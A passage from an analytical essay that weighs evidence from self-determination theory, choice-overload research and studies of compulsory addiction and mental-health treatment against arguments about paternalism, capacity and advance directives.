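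Another safeguard is to keep whoever enrols participants from knowing which group the next person will join. Without it, a recruiter might steer the keenest patients into the new treatment. The roughly 60% of studies with this safeguard found effects on autonomous motivation that were about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than in the rest. This result also comes from the long list of comparisons and could be due to chance. But the safeguard was introduced to prevent this kind of exaggeration, so the result deserves more weight than an unexpected one would.

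### Who does the pooling

Ryan is an author of four of the five reviews discussed so far, Deci of two, and Geoffrey Williams, who led the Smokers' Health Study, of the one by Ntoumanis and colleagues. Their knowledge of the literature helps them review it, and they published unflattering results, including the one for physical health. But a reviewer makes many small decisions about which studies to include, how to code a treatment and which outliers to remove, and people who have spent decades on a theory may make those decisions in its favour without meaning to.

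A protocol published in advance would limit this freedom. Ryan and colleagues did not preregister their review of 60 meta-analyses, and they began with their own files and the website of the Center for Self-Determination Theory before searching the usual databases. They conclude that the evidence strongly supports the theory's relevance to health care and other fields. But a meta-analysis of surveys is no better at showing causes than the surveys in it. The reviews also overlap, so a trial included in two of them is counted twice.

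Ryan and colleagues also argue for more generous labels for effect sizes. By the traditional standard of the statistician Jacob Cohen, a correlation of 0.10 is small, 0.30 is medium and 0.50 is large. Later researchers suggested lower thresholds based on the correlations psychologists report, with 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large. There is a good case for the change, since most outcomes have many causes and no single one is likely to explain much. However, with groups of equal size, a treatment effect of 0.3 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15, which is between small and medium even on the newer scale.

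Publication bias is harder to detect. It arises when studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so reviewers see an unusually successful selection. A trial with 20 people in each group usually reaches statistical significance only if the difference is above about 0.6 standard deviations. If journals printed only the significant successes, even a useless treatment would seem to have a large effect. Of the 73 studies in the review by Ntoumanis and colleagues, 68 were journal articles. The researchers looked for unpublished work through an email list for people who study the theory, which brought in one more article, and through personal contacts, which brought in ten studies. A team that had tested the theory once, found no benefit and moved on would probably not be on the email list.

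### The diabetes trials

Mathiesen, Zoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-determination theory interventions versus usual care in people with diabetes*, used the strictest methods of any of these reviews. They published a protocol first, included only randomised trials, and looked for harms as well as benefits. They found 11 trials with 6,059 participants. Some tested treatments based directly on the theory, and others tested guided self-determination, a related method in which patients work through reflection sheets.

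All 11 trials were at high risk of bias by a strict standard, which a trial failed if it was weak or unclear on even one of several points. One point was whether patients and staff knew who was getting the treatment, and hardly any trial of counselling could pass it. But all 11 trials had problems on at least two points, and several lost many participants before the end.

The treatments raised autonomous motivation by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 7 by the end of treatment, and it was still 0.30 points higher at the longest follow-up. Controlled motivation did not change. The average difference in quality of life was 0.00 points, and Mathiesen and colleagues conclude that they found no effect.

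Mathiesen and colleagues found no effect on quality of life, but their data don't show that there is none. Only three of the trials provided usable figures on quality of life at the end of treatment, with 225 participants between them, less than 4% of the total. These trials used the WHO-5, a short questionnaire about wellbeing. Mathiesen and colleagues give its range as 0 to 25, but the standard deviation they report, 18 points, is possible only on the version that runs from 0 to 100. Their 95% interval runs from −4.85 to 4.86, so the data are compatible with a gain or a loss of nearly 5 points, or about 0.27 standard deviations. That is almost as large as the effect of 0.29 on psychological health that Ntoumanis and colleagues found, so the two reviews contradict each other much less than their conclusions suggest.

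Mathiesen and colleagues calculated that they needed 186 participants to detect or rule out a difference of 9 points, which is half a standard deviation. The number needed grows with the square of the precision required, so for a difference of d points it is about

186 × (9 / d)²

Detecting a difference of 5.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, would take about 520 participants, and detecting 3.6 points would take more than 1,100. With 225 participants, the researchers could expect to detect only an effect considerably larger than the theory gives reason to expect. They also calculated a wider interval to allow for sparse data, from −11.83 to 11.83, which doesn't exclude even a 9-point difference. So many participants had dropped out that the missing answers alone could have changed the result.

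The same caution applies to diabetes distress, the worry and discouragement of living with the illness. At the longest follow-up, distress was 5.31 points lower with treatment on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from 11.12 lower to 0.50 higher. Members of the review team had treated 6 points as the smallest change that would matter to patients when planning their own trial, and the review can't rule out a benefit of that size.

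The results for blood sugar are more mixed than "no effect" suggests. The usual measure, HbA1c, reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Three trials that randomised individual patients found practically no difference at the end of treatment. A Chinese trial that randomised groups of patients found a fall of 4.63 mmol/mol, which would be a worthwhile improvement for many people. At the longest follow-up, three trials with 384 patients found an average fall of 3.19 mmol/mol. This would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the stricter level that Mathiesen and colleagues used because they were testing several outcomes. The largest trial, a Danish one with about 4,000 patients, found a difference of only 0.40 mmol/mol and no improvement in autonomous motivation.

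The way the Danish trial delivered its training could explain that last result. It trained nurses, not patients, and 22 of the 34 nurses it trained completed the full course, so patients may have noticed little difference. A defender of the theory could fairly say that the trial tested a training course more than autonomy support. But a health service would have to rely on such courses, so the result matters to anyone who hopes to spread the benefits widely.

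Some patients may have done worse with the treatment. In one Danish trial, guided self-determination seems to have increased distress among teenagers with an average age of 15. An American trial of a treatment based on self-determination theory also found slightly more distress in the treated group, although Mathiesen and colleagues criticise the trial's methods. A teenager who has coped by not thinking about his diabetes, for example, may feel worse after several conversations about what it means to him. None of the 11 trials reported serious harms as an outcome, so their frequency is unknown.

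Vibeke Zoffmann, the review's second author, developed guided self-determination and ran some of the included trials. She had reason to want a positive finding, which makes the negative one more credible.

The trials improved patients' motives without a detectable gain in wellbeing, which is close to what the pooled surveys would predict, even though it looks bad for the theory. Autonomous motivation rose by 0.42 points, just under half a standard deviation. In Ng and colleagues' model, autonomous motivation had a coefficient of 0.06 for psychological health. If that coefficient were causal and applied to these patients, their improved motives would raise wellbeing by about 0.03 standard deviations, or half a point on the WHO-5. By the formula above, a trial would need around 60,000 participants to detect a gain that small.

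Patients might gain more than half a point out of a hundred through greater competence or a better relationship with their nurse. But a gain of half a point is unlikely to change the mind of a paternalist who thinks pressure could prevent a stroke.

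## Choice across cultures and among many options

Supporting autonomy includes offering people real options, and counsellors who do this usually assume people want to choose for themselves. The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper challenged this assumption in two papers. In one, some children did better when they believed their mothers had chosen for them. In the other, shoppers bought less when they had more to choose from. If choosing is good only for some people, or only up to a point, someone who cares about welfare will sometimes want to take choices away.

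### Puzzles chosen by mothers and strangers

Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, gave anagrams to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco, half of them Anglo American and half Asian American. According to Roberto's (2010) summary of Iyengar's account, one group saw six piles of puzzles and a set of coloured markers and were told that they could choose. The experimenter told a second group that she had chosen for them, and a third group that their mothers had. In fact, the researchers gave the second and third groups the puzzles that the first group had picked, so that all three groups did the same work. They counted the anagrams each child solved and timed how long the child kept working on anagrams in a free period afterwards.

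Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and less motivated when either their mothers or the experimenter chose for them. Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen. The experimenter's choices did not have this effect, so these children were not simply more obedient. In a second study, which used a computer game, Asian American children were also more motivated when their classmates chose for them than when pupils at another school did.

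Iyengar and Lepper attribute the difference to how people see themselves. Someone who grows up thinking of herself as separate from others may take a choice someone else makes for her as an intrusion. If she thinks of herself as part of a family, she may take her mother's choice as partly her own. In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar later described this as a difference between personal and collective agency.

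The children could not have chosen badly, because one pile of anagrams was about as good as another. A mother's knowledge of her child could not have improved the choice, and the mothers had not actually chosen anything. The experiment is good evidence about how children respond when they believe someone has chosen for them, but much weaker evidence about cases like that of the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, where one option may be much worse than another.

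### Too many jams

For their second paper, *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in an expensive grocery shop, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. Everyone who stopped got a coupon for a dollar off. The large display attracted about 60% of passing shoppers and the small one about 40%. But Jarrett (2009) recounts in *Is less always more?* that 30% of the people offered six jams bought one, compared with only 3% of those offered 24.

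The large display sold less jam in total, so drawing in people who had no intention of buying can't be the only reason for its lower purchase rate. About 12 of every 100 shoppers who passed the small display bought jam (40% × 30%), compared with about 2 of every 100 who passed the large one (60% × 3%). In a related experiment, people who picked a chocolate from a selection of 6 were more satisfied than people who picked from 30. People who had no choice were no more satisfied than either group.

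Other researchers have had trouble replicating the effect. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd looked for the conditions that produce it in three studies, in which 598 people chose between restaurants, charities or music downloads. Jarrett reports that the effect failed to appear in many of their experiments. In *Can there ever be too many options?* (2010), the same researchers pooled 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The average effect of adding options was virtually zero, though the experiments differed a good deal.

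As with the pooled health trials, an average can hide gains in some cases and losses in others. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, argue that something like this has happened. They name four conditions that make overload more likely:

1. The options are complex, for example because each is better in some ways and worse in others.
2. The decision is difficult, perhaps because time is short.
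3. People are unsure what they prefer.
4. People mean to pick something and not just look around.

When Chernev and colleagues take these conditions into account, the overall effect is significant. Scheibehenne and colleagues had also found conditions that seemed to matter, but none was enough to produce overload. Reviewers still disagree. Uri Simonsohn and colleagues (2014) found little support for overload in the published results, while Blakeley McShane and Ulf Böckenholt (2018) found strong evidence for it.

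Having too few options may be a more common problem than having too many. Elena Reutskaja, Iyengar and colleagues (2022) asked people in six countries about the choices they had. According to *Overchoice and motivation* (2023), a student-written review, feeling short of choice predicted dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling there was too much. This is survey evidence, so dissatisfied people may just have been more likely to complain about their options.

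All four of Chernev's conditions could apply to the woman with the tablets. There are many drugs for high blood pressure, they have different side effects, she has tried only one of them, and she has to do something tomorrow morning. Listing every drug would probably not help her. An assistant would do better to describe two or three that she could discuss with her doctor, and offer the rest if she wants them. Overload is a reason to shorten the list, but not to make the final choice for her. The assistant should also explain how it selected those drugs, because shortening the list gives it some power over what she chooses.

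### Endorsing what somebody else chose

Self-determination theorists answer both of Iyengar and Lepper's papers by separating autonomy from choice. They define autonomy as endorsement, so more options don't necessarily give a person more of it, and she may have none if she dislikes every option. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) distinguish autonomy from independence, so in their terms a child who is glad to do the puzzle her mother picked is both dependent and autonomous. Deci and Ryan therefore suggested that the Asian American children had internalised their mothers' choices, and that closeness to their mothers had made this easier.

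If that is right, a child's response should depend on how close she feels to the person who chooses. Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, tested this with Chinese children in Hong Kong. They first questioned 56 children who were taking after-school courses such as art or karate. Children who had picked their own course rated their motivation at 5.09 out of 6, compared with 4.51 for children whose mothers had picked it. But Bao and Lam detected no such difference among children who felt close to their mothers. They recognized that these mothers might simply have chosen the courses their children would have chosen anyway.

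They therefore ran two experiments in which no adult actually made a choice. The children searched a grid of Chinese characters for hidden words. Some picked their puzzle's theme, while others read that their mother, or in the second experiment their teacher, had picked it. Again, children who felt distant from the adult were less motivated when they had not chosen the theme themselves, while children who felt close were about equally motivated either way.

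Bao and Lam's experiments only partly replicate the American result. Overall, the Hong Kong children were more motivated by their own choices, and even those closest to their mothers did not prefer their mothers' choices. The children who chose for themselves also found more words, averaging 16.1 compared with 13.5 in the experiment with mothers, and 16.7 compared with 12.8 in the one with teachers. Bao and Lam found no sign that closeness narrowed this gap, so a child who was equally motivated when her mother chose the puzzle may still have found fewer words.

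There are several reasons for caution about these experiments:

- Bao and Lam assigned whole classes to the conditions, with only one class in each. If one class was tired or had a better teacher that year, the difference would look like an effect of choice.
- They told the children whose mothers had supposedly chosen that other pupils had picked for themselves. Some of these children may have been less keen because they felt unfairly treated.
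- The motivation scale stopped at 6. Judging by the regression results, children who felt close to their mothers scored about 5.3 even when they had not chosen, so there was little room for a choice to raise their scores.

Bao and Lam acknowledge that they did not measure internalisation in these three studies either. In a fourth study, 99 children rated their reasons for doing schoolwork. Those with more autonomous reasons reported trying harder, whether or not they felt close to their teacher. Bao and Lam take this as evidence that autonomy and choice differ, since closeness changed the effect of choice but not the effect of autonomy. But the fourth study was not an experiment, and a child who says she works because learning is fun will probably also say that she tries hard. None of the studies had a European comparison group, so closeness may matter just as much to children elsewhere.

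### Autonomy and happiness in different countries

Surveys give the theory broader support. In *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), Chirkov, Ryan and two colleagues asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices. In all four countries, people who followed practices because they valued them, rather than because of social pressure, tended to report greater wellbeing. This held for both collectivist and individualist practices, as the theory predicts. People also seemed to internalise practices that treat people as equals more fully than practices that rank them. In a culture that expects young people to defer to their elders, many may therefore defer without endorsing the practice.

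Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2017), in *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, pooled 36 samples with 12,906 participants, mostly around college age. The correlation between felt autonomy and wellbeing was 0.48 in the United States and 0.43 in East Asia. The difference was not statistically significant, but the review had only a 41% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.08, which the researchers count as small. The review is therefore stronger evidence that autonomy is associated with wellbeing in both places than that the association is equally strong in both.

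Newer reviews don't suggest that autonomy is a uniquely Western need either. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) found that young people's autonomy correlated more strongly with wellbeing in more collectivist countries, although its link with distress was stronger in the United States and Canada than in East Asia or Europe. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) analysed 881 samples and found broadly similar results across cultures. They also found that the link between autonomy support and autonomous motivation was weaker in more individualist countries.

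These are correlations, and cheerful people may give favourable answers to everything. The wording of the questionnaires is also a problem. More than half the samples in Yu and colleagues' review used a scale on which people rate whether they feel "free to decide for myself how to live my life". A woman who happily leaves large decisions to her parents might disagree with that statement and so get a low autonomy score, although she may have plenty of autonomy by the theory's definition.

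This makes the surveys imperfect evidence for the theory's reply to Iyengar and Lepper. They suggest that people in East Asia who feel free to decide for themselves tend to be happier, which counts against the view that choice matters only to Westerners. But they don't isolate people who endorse decisions that others made for them. To do that, researchers have to ask separately who makes a decision and how the person feels about it. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013) did this for family decisions in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*. Yu and colleagues also cite Van Petegem and colleagues (2013), who measured independence and endorsement separately and found that only endorsement predicted wellbeing.

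### What the reply costs

The theory's reply may well be correct. It fits the Asian American children's results, and ordinary experience too, since most people have followed somebody else's plan gladly. But it changes what the theory recommends. The two distinctions give four possible cases for the woman with the tablets:

| | She endorses what happens | She does not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| She decides | She weighs the risk and carries on with her tablets | She throws them away to spite her husband |
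| Someone else decides | Her doctor switches her to another drug without asking, and she is pleased | Her husband stands over her until she swallows one |

Self-determination theorists predict that she will do better in the left-hand column. A Kantian objects to both cases in the bottom row, even the one in which she is pleased, because the doctor made a decision that was hers to make. If she had asked him to choose for her, the case would belong in the top row, because she would have decided who should choose. The children in these experiments had not asked anyone to choose for them.

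If autonomy means choosing for oneself, evidence that autonomy is good for people is a reason to leave choices to them, though the Asian American children are an exception. If autonomy means endorsing a decision, whoever makes it, the children are no longer an exception, but the evidence also stops being a reason to leave people their choices. An adviser can get someone to endorse a decision by letting her make it, or by earning enough trust that she is content for him to make it. A paternalist could therefore accept every finding in this field, win people's trust by being warm and reliable, and then decide for them.

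The trust doesn't have to be well placed. In both Bao and Lam's experiments and Iyengar and Lepper's, children did well with choices they believed their mothers had made, though their mothers had made none. So the children were not endorsing an actual decision by someone who knew and loved them.

Self-determination theorists could require more than a feeling of agreement. Chirkov describes autonomous people as able to reflect on the practices of their culture and then accept or reject them. By that standard, the woman would have to know about the switch and be able to refuse it, not just be pleased with the new drug. This would secure much of what a Kantian wants for her, although the doctor could still act first and ask afterwards. But the pooled surveys mostly record whether people feel free or willing, not whether they considered refusing and could have done so, so less of the existing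 evidence applies to a stricter definition of endorsement.

A more practical reason to let people choose is that advisers often don't know how much people trust them. In Hong Kong, choosing helped the children who felt distant from the adult and did not detectably harm those who felt close, so an adviser who was unsure would do best to offer the choice. But this assumes, as the experiments did, that no option is better than another. If one drug is plainly better for the woman, and her doctor has known her long enough to be confident that she will be glad he prescribed it, the evidence about endorsement gives him no reason to ask her first.

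## Compulsory treatment in addiction and mental health crisis

Compulsory treatment is for people who refuse care. A doctor may never have to overrule a patient who trusts him enough to follow his advice. The case for compulsion looks strongest when someone is addicted to heroin or in a suicidal crisis, because they may be in immediate danger and their illness may be part of why they refuse.

### Forced treatment for addiction

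Collins (2025), in *Narrative Review of the Literature on Involuntary Treatment for Substance Use Disorder*, distinguishes two practices that researchers often confuse. In involuntary treatment, the authorities hold someone in a locked facility whether or not they agree. In mandated treatment, a court lets someone choose between treatment and a penalty, such as jail or losing custody of their children. The distinction is useful, though Collins is not neutral, since her research centre thinks involuntary treatment should be a rare last resort.

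*The Effectiveness of Compulsory Drug Treatment* (Werb, Kamarulzaman and colleagues, 2015) found only nine studies that met its criteria, with 10,699 participants in total. None was randomised. Three found that compulsion made no difference, two found more reoffending, two found some benefit, and the other two had unclear results and no comparison group. Collins counts only five of the nine as studies of involuntary treatment in the strict sense.

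One of the nine studies followed 2,095 American veterans. After a year, 61.0% of those whom the courts had ordered into treatment were abstinent, compared with 48.1% of other veterans in trouble with the law and 43.8% of those with no legal trouble. After five years the figures were 45.4%, 49.8% and 46.4%, and the differences were no longer significant. The veterans under court orders had less severe problems at the start, so the orders may explain little of their higher abstinence rate after one year.

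The two favourable studies are weaker evidence than they seem. In Dallas, 21% of offenders who completed six months of mandated residential treatment were in prison within two years, compared with 30% of those who dropped out. But the figure for a random sample of people on probation was 23%, close to the rate for those who completed treatment. People who finish a programme are often those who would have done well without it. This may also explain why women in Portland, Oregon, who stayed in treatment longer were less likely to use drugs in the week after leaving.

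Newer reviews have not found much more. Collins reports that Bahji and colleagues (2023) included eight studies of involuntary treatment, none of which showed a clear reduction in drug use. *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders* (Campbell, Cowie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of mandated treatment outside prison, seven of them randomised. It detected no effect on drug test results or depression, but the drug test comparison included only ten people. None of the studies reported quality of life.

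Much of the treatment in these studies was also poor. A Chinese study of 615 heroin users found no significant difference between compulsory and voluntary detoxification, but 98% of them relapsed within a year. When a treatment fails nearly everybody, comparing the two groups shows little about the effect of compulsion. Compulsory centres in Chongqing commonly offered physical exercise and moral education. *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* cites evidence that methadone, a substitute for heroin, halves the death rate among heroin users enrolled in treatment, so court-ordered methadone might do more good than court-ordered exercise. To isolate the effect of compulsion, researchers would have to give the same effective treatment to people who were forced to accept it and people who were free to refuse.

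### Deaths after release

Compulsory treatment may also be dangerous. After weeks without heroin, people lose their tolerance, and a dose they used to manage can kill them. Collins cites a Swedish study by Ledberg and Reitan (2022), in which the risk of death was 2.6 to 3.7 times higher in the first two weeks after release than later. The study compares the same group of people at different times, so the higher risk can't be explained by these people being more ill than other drug users. But it doesn't show whether more people died after release than were saved by the time in care.

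People who enter treatment willingly face a similar danger when they leave. *Admissions to publicly-funded residential treatment for opioid use disorder* reports that 1 in 71 people suffered opioid poisoning within a month of leaving residential treatment in Ontario. The rate was higher among people mandated to attend.

Scarpa, Grahn and Lundgren (2023), in *Compulsory care of individuals with severe substance use disorders*, followed 25,125 Swedish adults whom social workers had assessed for alcohol or drug problems. Among those who later entered compulsory care, 13.5% died of causes related to alcohol or drugs, compared with 5.4% of the rest. Each additional 100 days in care was associated with 48% higher odds of an alcohol-related death and 41% higher odds of a drug-related one. The pattern remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, sex, immigrant background and severity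 of alcohol or drug use.

But Scarpa and colleagues measured severity at the first assessment, and a court might order care years later. Someone whose situation had become much worse in the meantime would be more likely both to enter care and to die. They are right that their findings don't strongly support the view that compulsory care saves lives, but they go too far when they say they can rule out that it lowers the risk of death. They also note that people can spend up to six months in Swedish compulsory care, usually without any medical or psychological therapy.

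### Doctors who must stay sober to keep their licences

Doctors who are addicted to alcohol or drugs seem to do very well when they are pressured into treatment. As *Treating Alcoholism As a Chronic Disease* describes, American states make them complete intensive treatment, stay abstinent and take random drug tests for several years if they want to go on practising. *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) traced 904 doctors from 16 of these programmes. Of the 802 whose outcomes were known, 647 (81%) completed treatment and went back to work under supervision. Only 19% of those 647 tested positive for alcohol or drugs even once in five years.

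That 19% leaves out the doctors who failed the programme. Subtracting the 126 who tested positive from the 647 leaves 521 doctors who completed treatment and never had a positive test. They make up 65% of the doctors with known outcomes and 58% of all 904. This is still a good result, but less startling than the usual summary.

The result is also hard to apply to other people. McLellan and colleagues had no comparison group, and they selected the 16 programmes deliberately rather than at random. Doctors usually have a good income and a career to go back to. *Characteristics and outcomes of doctors in a substance dependence monitoring programme* (Brewster, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2008) followed 100 Canadian doctors, of whom 66% were married or living with a partner and 71% had no known relapse. Someone without a professional licence can't be threatened with losing it, and an unemployed man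 with no family may have nothing comparable to lose.

These programmes resemble contingency management, in that a clean test protects something the person values. Self-determination theorists would expect trouble when the pressure ends, but the study can't test this because the doctors were still under supervision when researchers counted their positive tests. The programmes are also not wholly paternalistic, since they are partly meant to protect patients and a doctor who objects can leave the profession.

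### Conditions on leaving hospital

Many countries use a milder form of compulsion for people with severe mental illness. A community treatment order lets a psychiatrist discharge a patient on conditions, such as keeping appointments, and recall the patient to hospital if necessary. Burns and Molodynski (2014), in *Community treatment orders*, count more than 70 jurisdictions that have introduced such orders. Burns led the Oxford Community Treatment Order Evaluation Trial (OCTET), which randomly assigned 333 patients with psychosis in England to an order or to voluntary care after a short period of supervised leave.

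In their main report in *The Lancet* (2013), Burns and colleagues found that the first spell of compulsion after discharge lasted a median of 183 days with an order and 8 days without one. In each group, 36% of patients were back in hospital within a year. The 95% confidence interval for the risk of readmission ran from 25% lower with an order to 33% higher, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Burns and Molodynski suggest that teams consider giving up the orders and working on their relationships with patients instead.

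Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, objects that the trial enrolled the wrong patients and that the psychiatrists probably did not use their powers firmly. The second objection is only partly convincing, because psychiatrists recalled to hospital 40% of the 198 patients followed in *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years* (Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues, 2016).

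The complaint about the patients is harder to answer. A psychiatrist who was certain that a patient needed an order would be reluctant to leave the decision to random assignment. *Cost and quality-of-life impacts of community treatment orders (CTOs)* explains that patients also had to give informed consent to join, which would have excluded some of the most ill and the most hostile, whom orders might help. *The epistemic challenges of CTOs* mentions non-randomised, and therefore uncertain, research suggesting that orders may reduce deaths from preventable physical illness, possibly because patients see clinicians more often. OCTET was not designed to look for this benefit.

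### Borderline cases in Pittsburgh

A trial that sends suicidal people home at random is unlikely, so *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses a natural experiment in the emergency departments of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A doctor there can hold someone for up to five days after judging that mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others. Patients generally see whichever doctor is free next, and doctors differ a good deal in how readily they use this power. Evaluations by doctors near the reluctant end of the range led to a hospital stay 64% of the time, compared with 93% for doctors near the other end.

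Since patients reach the two kinds of doctor more or less by chance, any difference in what happens to them later is probably due to the difference in hospitalisation. The effect of hospitalisation is then

difference in outcome / difference in hospitalisation rate

Suppose deaths by suicide or overdose are 0.29 percentage points more common among patients who see the doctor who is readier to hospitalise. He hospitalises 29 more patients in every 100, so each additional stay raises the risk of such a death by 0.29 percentage points divided by 0.29, or one percentage point. The full analysis uses the same principle but compares doctors working in the same hospital at similar times.

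Emanuel and colleagues studied 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65. They estimate that 43% were judgment calls, in which some doctors would have hospitalised the patient and others would not. For these patients, hospitalisation raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the risk of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to 5.9%. In a simple comparison, there was no significant difference in either outcome between people who were hospitalised and those who were not. This may be because hospitalisation harms patients in the judgment-call group but protects others, so the effects cancel out.

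The researchers looked for explanations in other county records. Hospitalisation reduced employment and earnings, and some people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year began using one. More than half of the people evaluated had worked in the previous year, and someone who disappears for a week without notice may lose their job. The researchers found no sign that reduced drug tolerance explained the deaths, or that a hospital stay made people much more likely to take their medication or attend outpatient care.

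These findings are preliminary and depend on a fairly small number of deaths. The estimates imply that, of the roughly 7,150 borderline patients, about 80 would have died if doctors had released them all and about 150 if doctors had hospitalised them all. The method also assumes that a doctor affects later outcomes only by deciding whether to hospitalise. That could be false if doctors who release more people also spend longer planning patients' care at home. Emanuel and colleagues did check that patients' age, sex and other recorded characteristics did not predict which kind of doctor they saw.

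If the estimates are roughly right, they support one part of Mill's case against paternalism. Interfering does more good than harm only when the person interfering can pick out people who are likely enough to benefit. Here, trained doctors who had met the patient seem to have done more harm than good on average when they hospitalised people in cases where doctors would disagree. The study can't show what happens to patients whom every doctor would hospitalise, many of whom may be alive because they were hospitalised.

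### Restricting access to lethal means

Some forms of control don't require anyone to judge individuals. Governments can put up barriers at dangerous places, or make highly lethal products safer or harder to obtain. Where they have restricted a common means of suicide in these ways, deaths by that means have generally fallen, and in several countries total suicides have fallen too. Some people turn to other means, but not enough to cancel the benefit. The evidence comes mostly from comparing rates before and after a change, and other things may have changed at the same time. It is most convincing when deaths by the restricted means fall sharply and deaths by other means stay level.

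The usual explanation is that suicidal crises are often short. Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that most people who attempt suicide have planned it only very briefly. Someone who can't act during the worst hour may still be alive when it passes and they want help.

A barrier saves a person in crisis without changing his motives, and it works even if he resents it or never notices it. Self-determination theory barely applies to such cases, because it concerns how people respond to guidance, and a barrier gives none. This is a problem for the convergence argument. Even if autonomy support always did better than pressure, someone who cared only about welfare would still want the barrier as well as the sympathetic counsellor, although nobody asked the people it protects. A Kantian can accept most measures of this kind, because a person's authority over his own life does not oblige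 others to keep dangerous things within easy reach. But the agreement then depends on the measures placing little burden on everyone else, not on the benefits of feeling autonomous.

### Who is able to decide

Respect for someone's authority over his own life gives a clear reason to leave his decision alone only if he was able to make it. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain leaves him unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate his choice. Others must assume that an adult has capacity until there is good reason to think otherwise, and must give him practical help to decide before concluding that he can't. An unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity. If he does lack capacity, they must act in his best interests,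 which includes considering his wishes and values, and must look for a less restrictive way of helping him.

The hard cases are usually about whether a patient can weigh information. A man in heroin withdrawal may be able to repeat everything the doctor has told him about overdose and still be unable to give it any weight, because he can think only about the next dose. On another day he may weigh it well. But doctors may mistake a patient's disagreement for an inability to weigh the information. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets has considered her risk of a stroke and decided that her tiredness matters more, and a doctor can't call her incapable just because he would have chosen differently.

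In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg defends what he calls soft paternalism, the view that the state may stop someone from harming himself if his conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. The standard example is Mill's official who stops someone from crossing an unsafe bridge. Voluntariness requires more than capacity, since someone who can reason well may be acting on a false belief or under a threat. Feinberg asks for more assurance that a choice is voluntary when the harm is graver and harder to reverse.

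Feinberg doubted that this was really paternalism, since it protects people from things they haven't chosen. On his view, respect has different implications in different cases:

| Capacity | Example | What respect allows |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | A man refuses food because psychosis has convinced him that the nurses are poisoning it | Treatment in his best interests, guided by what he valued when well |
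| Doubtful | A distressed and drunk young woman threatens to kill herself, and nobody has yet been able to talk to her properly | Keeping her safe for long enough to find out |
| Intact | The woman with the tablets understands her risk and decides to stop | Advice and warnings, but no compulsion |

Respect for autonomy clearly rules out interference only when the patient has the capacity to decide, as when a competent patient refuses life support. When a patient lacks that capacity, someone who cares about respect and someone who cares about welfare can agree that he needs treatment, without relying on a theory of motivation. They may still disagree about how to treat him if, for example, he used to object to a particular drug.

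When a person's capacity to decide is in doubt, respect for autonomy limits how long others may interfere. In Pennsylvania a doctor must evaluate the person within two hours of arrival. Soft paternalism easily justifies holding a suicidal person for that long, but it doesn't automatically justify holding her for the next five days. If the doctor has found the patient capable of deciding, anyone who detains her for her own good needs another argument.

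Mental health law often permits compulsion even when a person has the capacity to decide. England's Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to detain some people who have capacity, and Pennsylvania's test is based on danger due to mental illness, not on the ability to decide. The research uses these legal criteria, so Emanuel and colleagues can't say whether the patients in their borderline cases had capacity. OCTET's patients could consent to a trial, but capacity depends on the decision, so they may or may not have been able to weigh a decision about medication. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether compulsion works better for people who lack capacity than for people who have it.

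### Asking in advance to be overruled

People whose capacity comes and goes can sometimes decide in advance how they will be treated. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult can refuse a treatment in advance, and the refusal usually binds doctors if she later loses capacity. Doctors can override it under the Mental Health Act, however, when the treatment is for mental disorder. Some people want to authorise treatment instead. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that her manic episodes begin with sleepless nights and lead her to spend all her savings. While well, she could write that her doctors should admit her to hospital when she stops sleeping, even if she says at the time that she feels very well. Dutch law recognises such directives.

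If she has lost capacity by the time her doctors act, welfare and respect both favour following her instructions. Compulsion then carries out her own decision, so it is not paternalism in the usual sense. The difficulty arises if she has asked them to act early, while she can still understand and weigh what is happening. Both the directive and her present refusal are her own decisions, and a competent adult can normally change her mind. One reason to follow the directive is that she has been through these episodes before and knows more about where they lead than most people know about their future. The directive is also far more limited than the slavery contract that Mill refused to enforce, because it lasts only for an episode and she can revoke it when she is well.

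Planning ahead might also reduce the need for compulsion. Claire Henderson and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 160 people with severe mental illness to ordinary care or to a joint crisis plan, which a patient draws up with the clinical team. Over 15 months, 13% of those with a plan experienced compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27% of the others. A larger trial by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), with 569 participants, found no significant difference (18% with a plan and 20% without). Patients with plans in that trial reported better relationships with their clinicians, so the plans may have been worthwhile even if they didn't reduce compulsion.

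### Being heard during compulsory care

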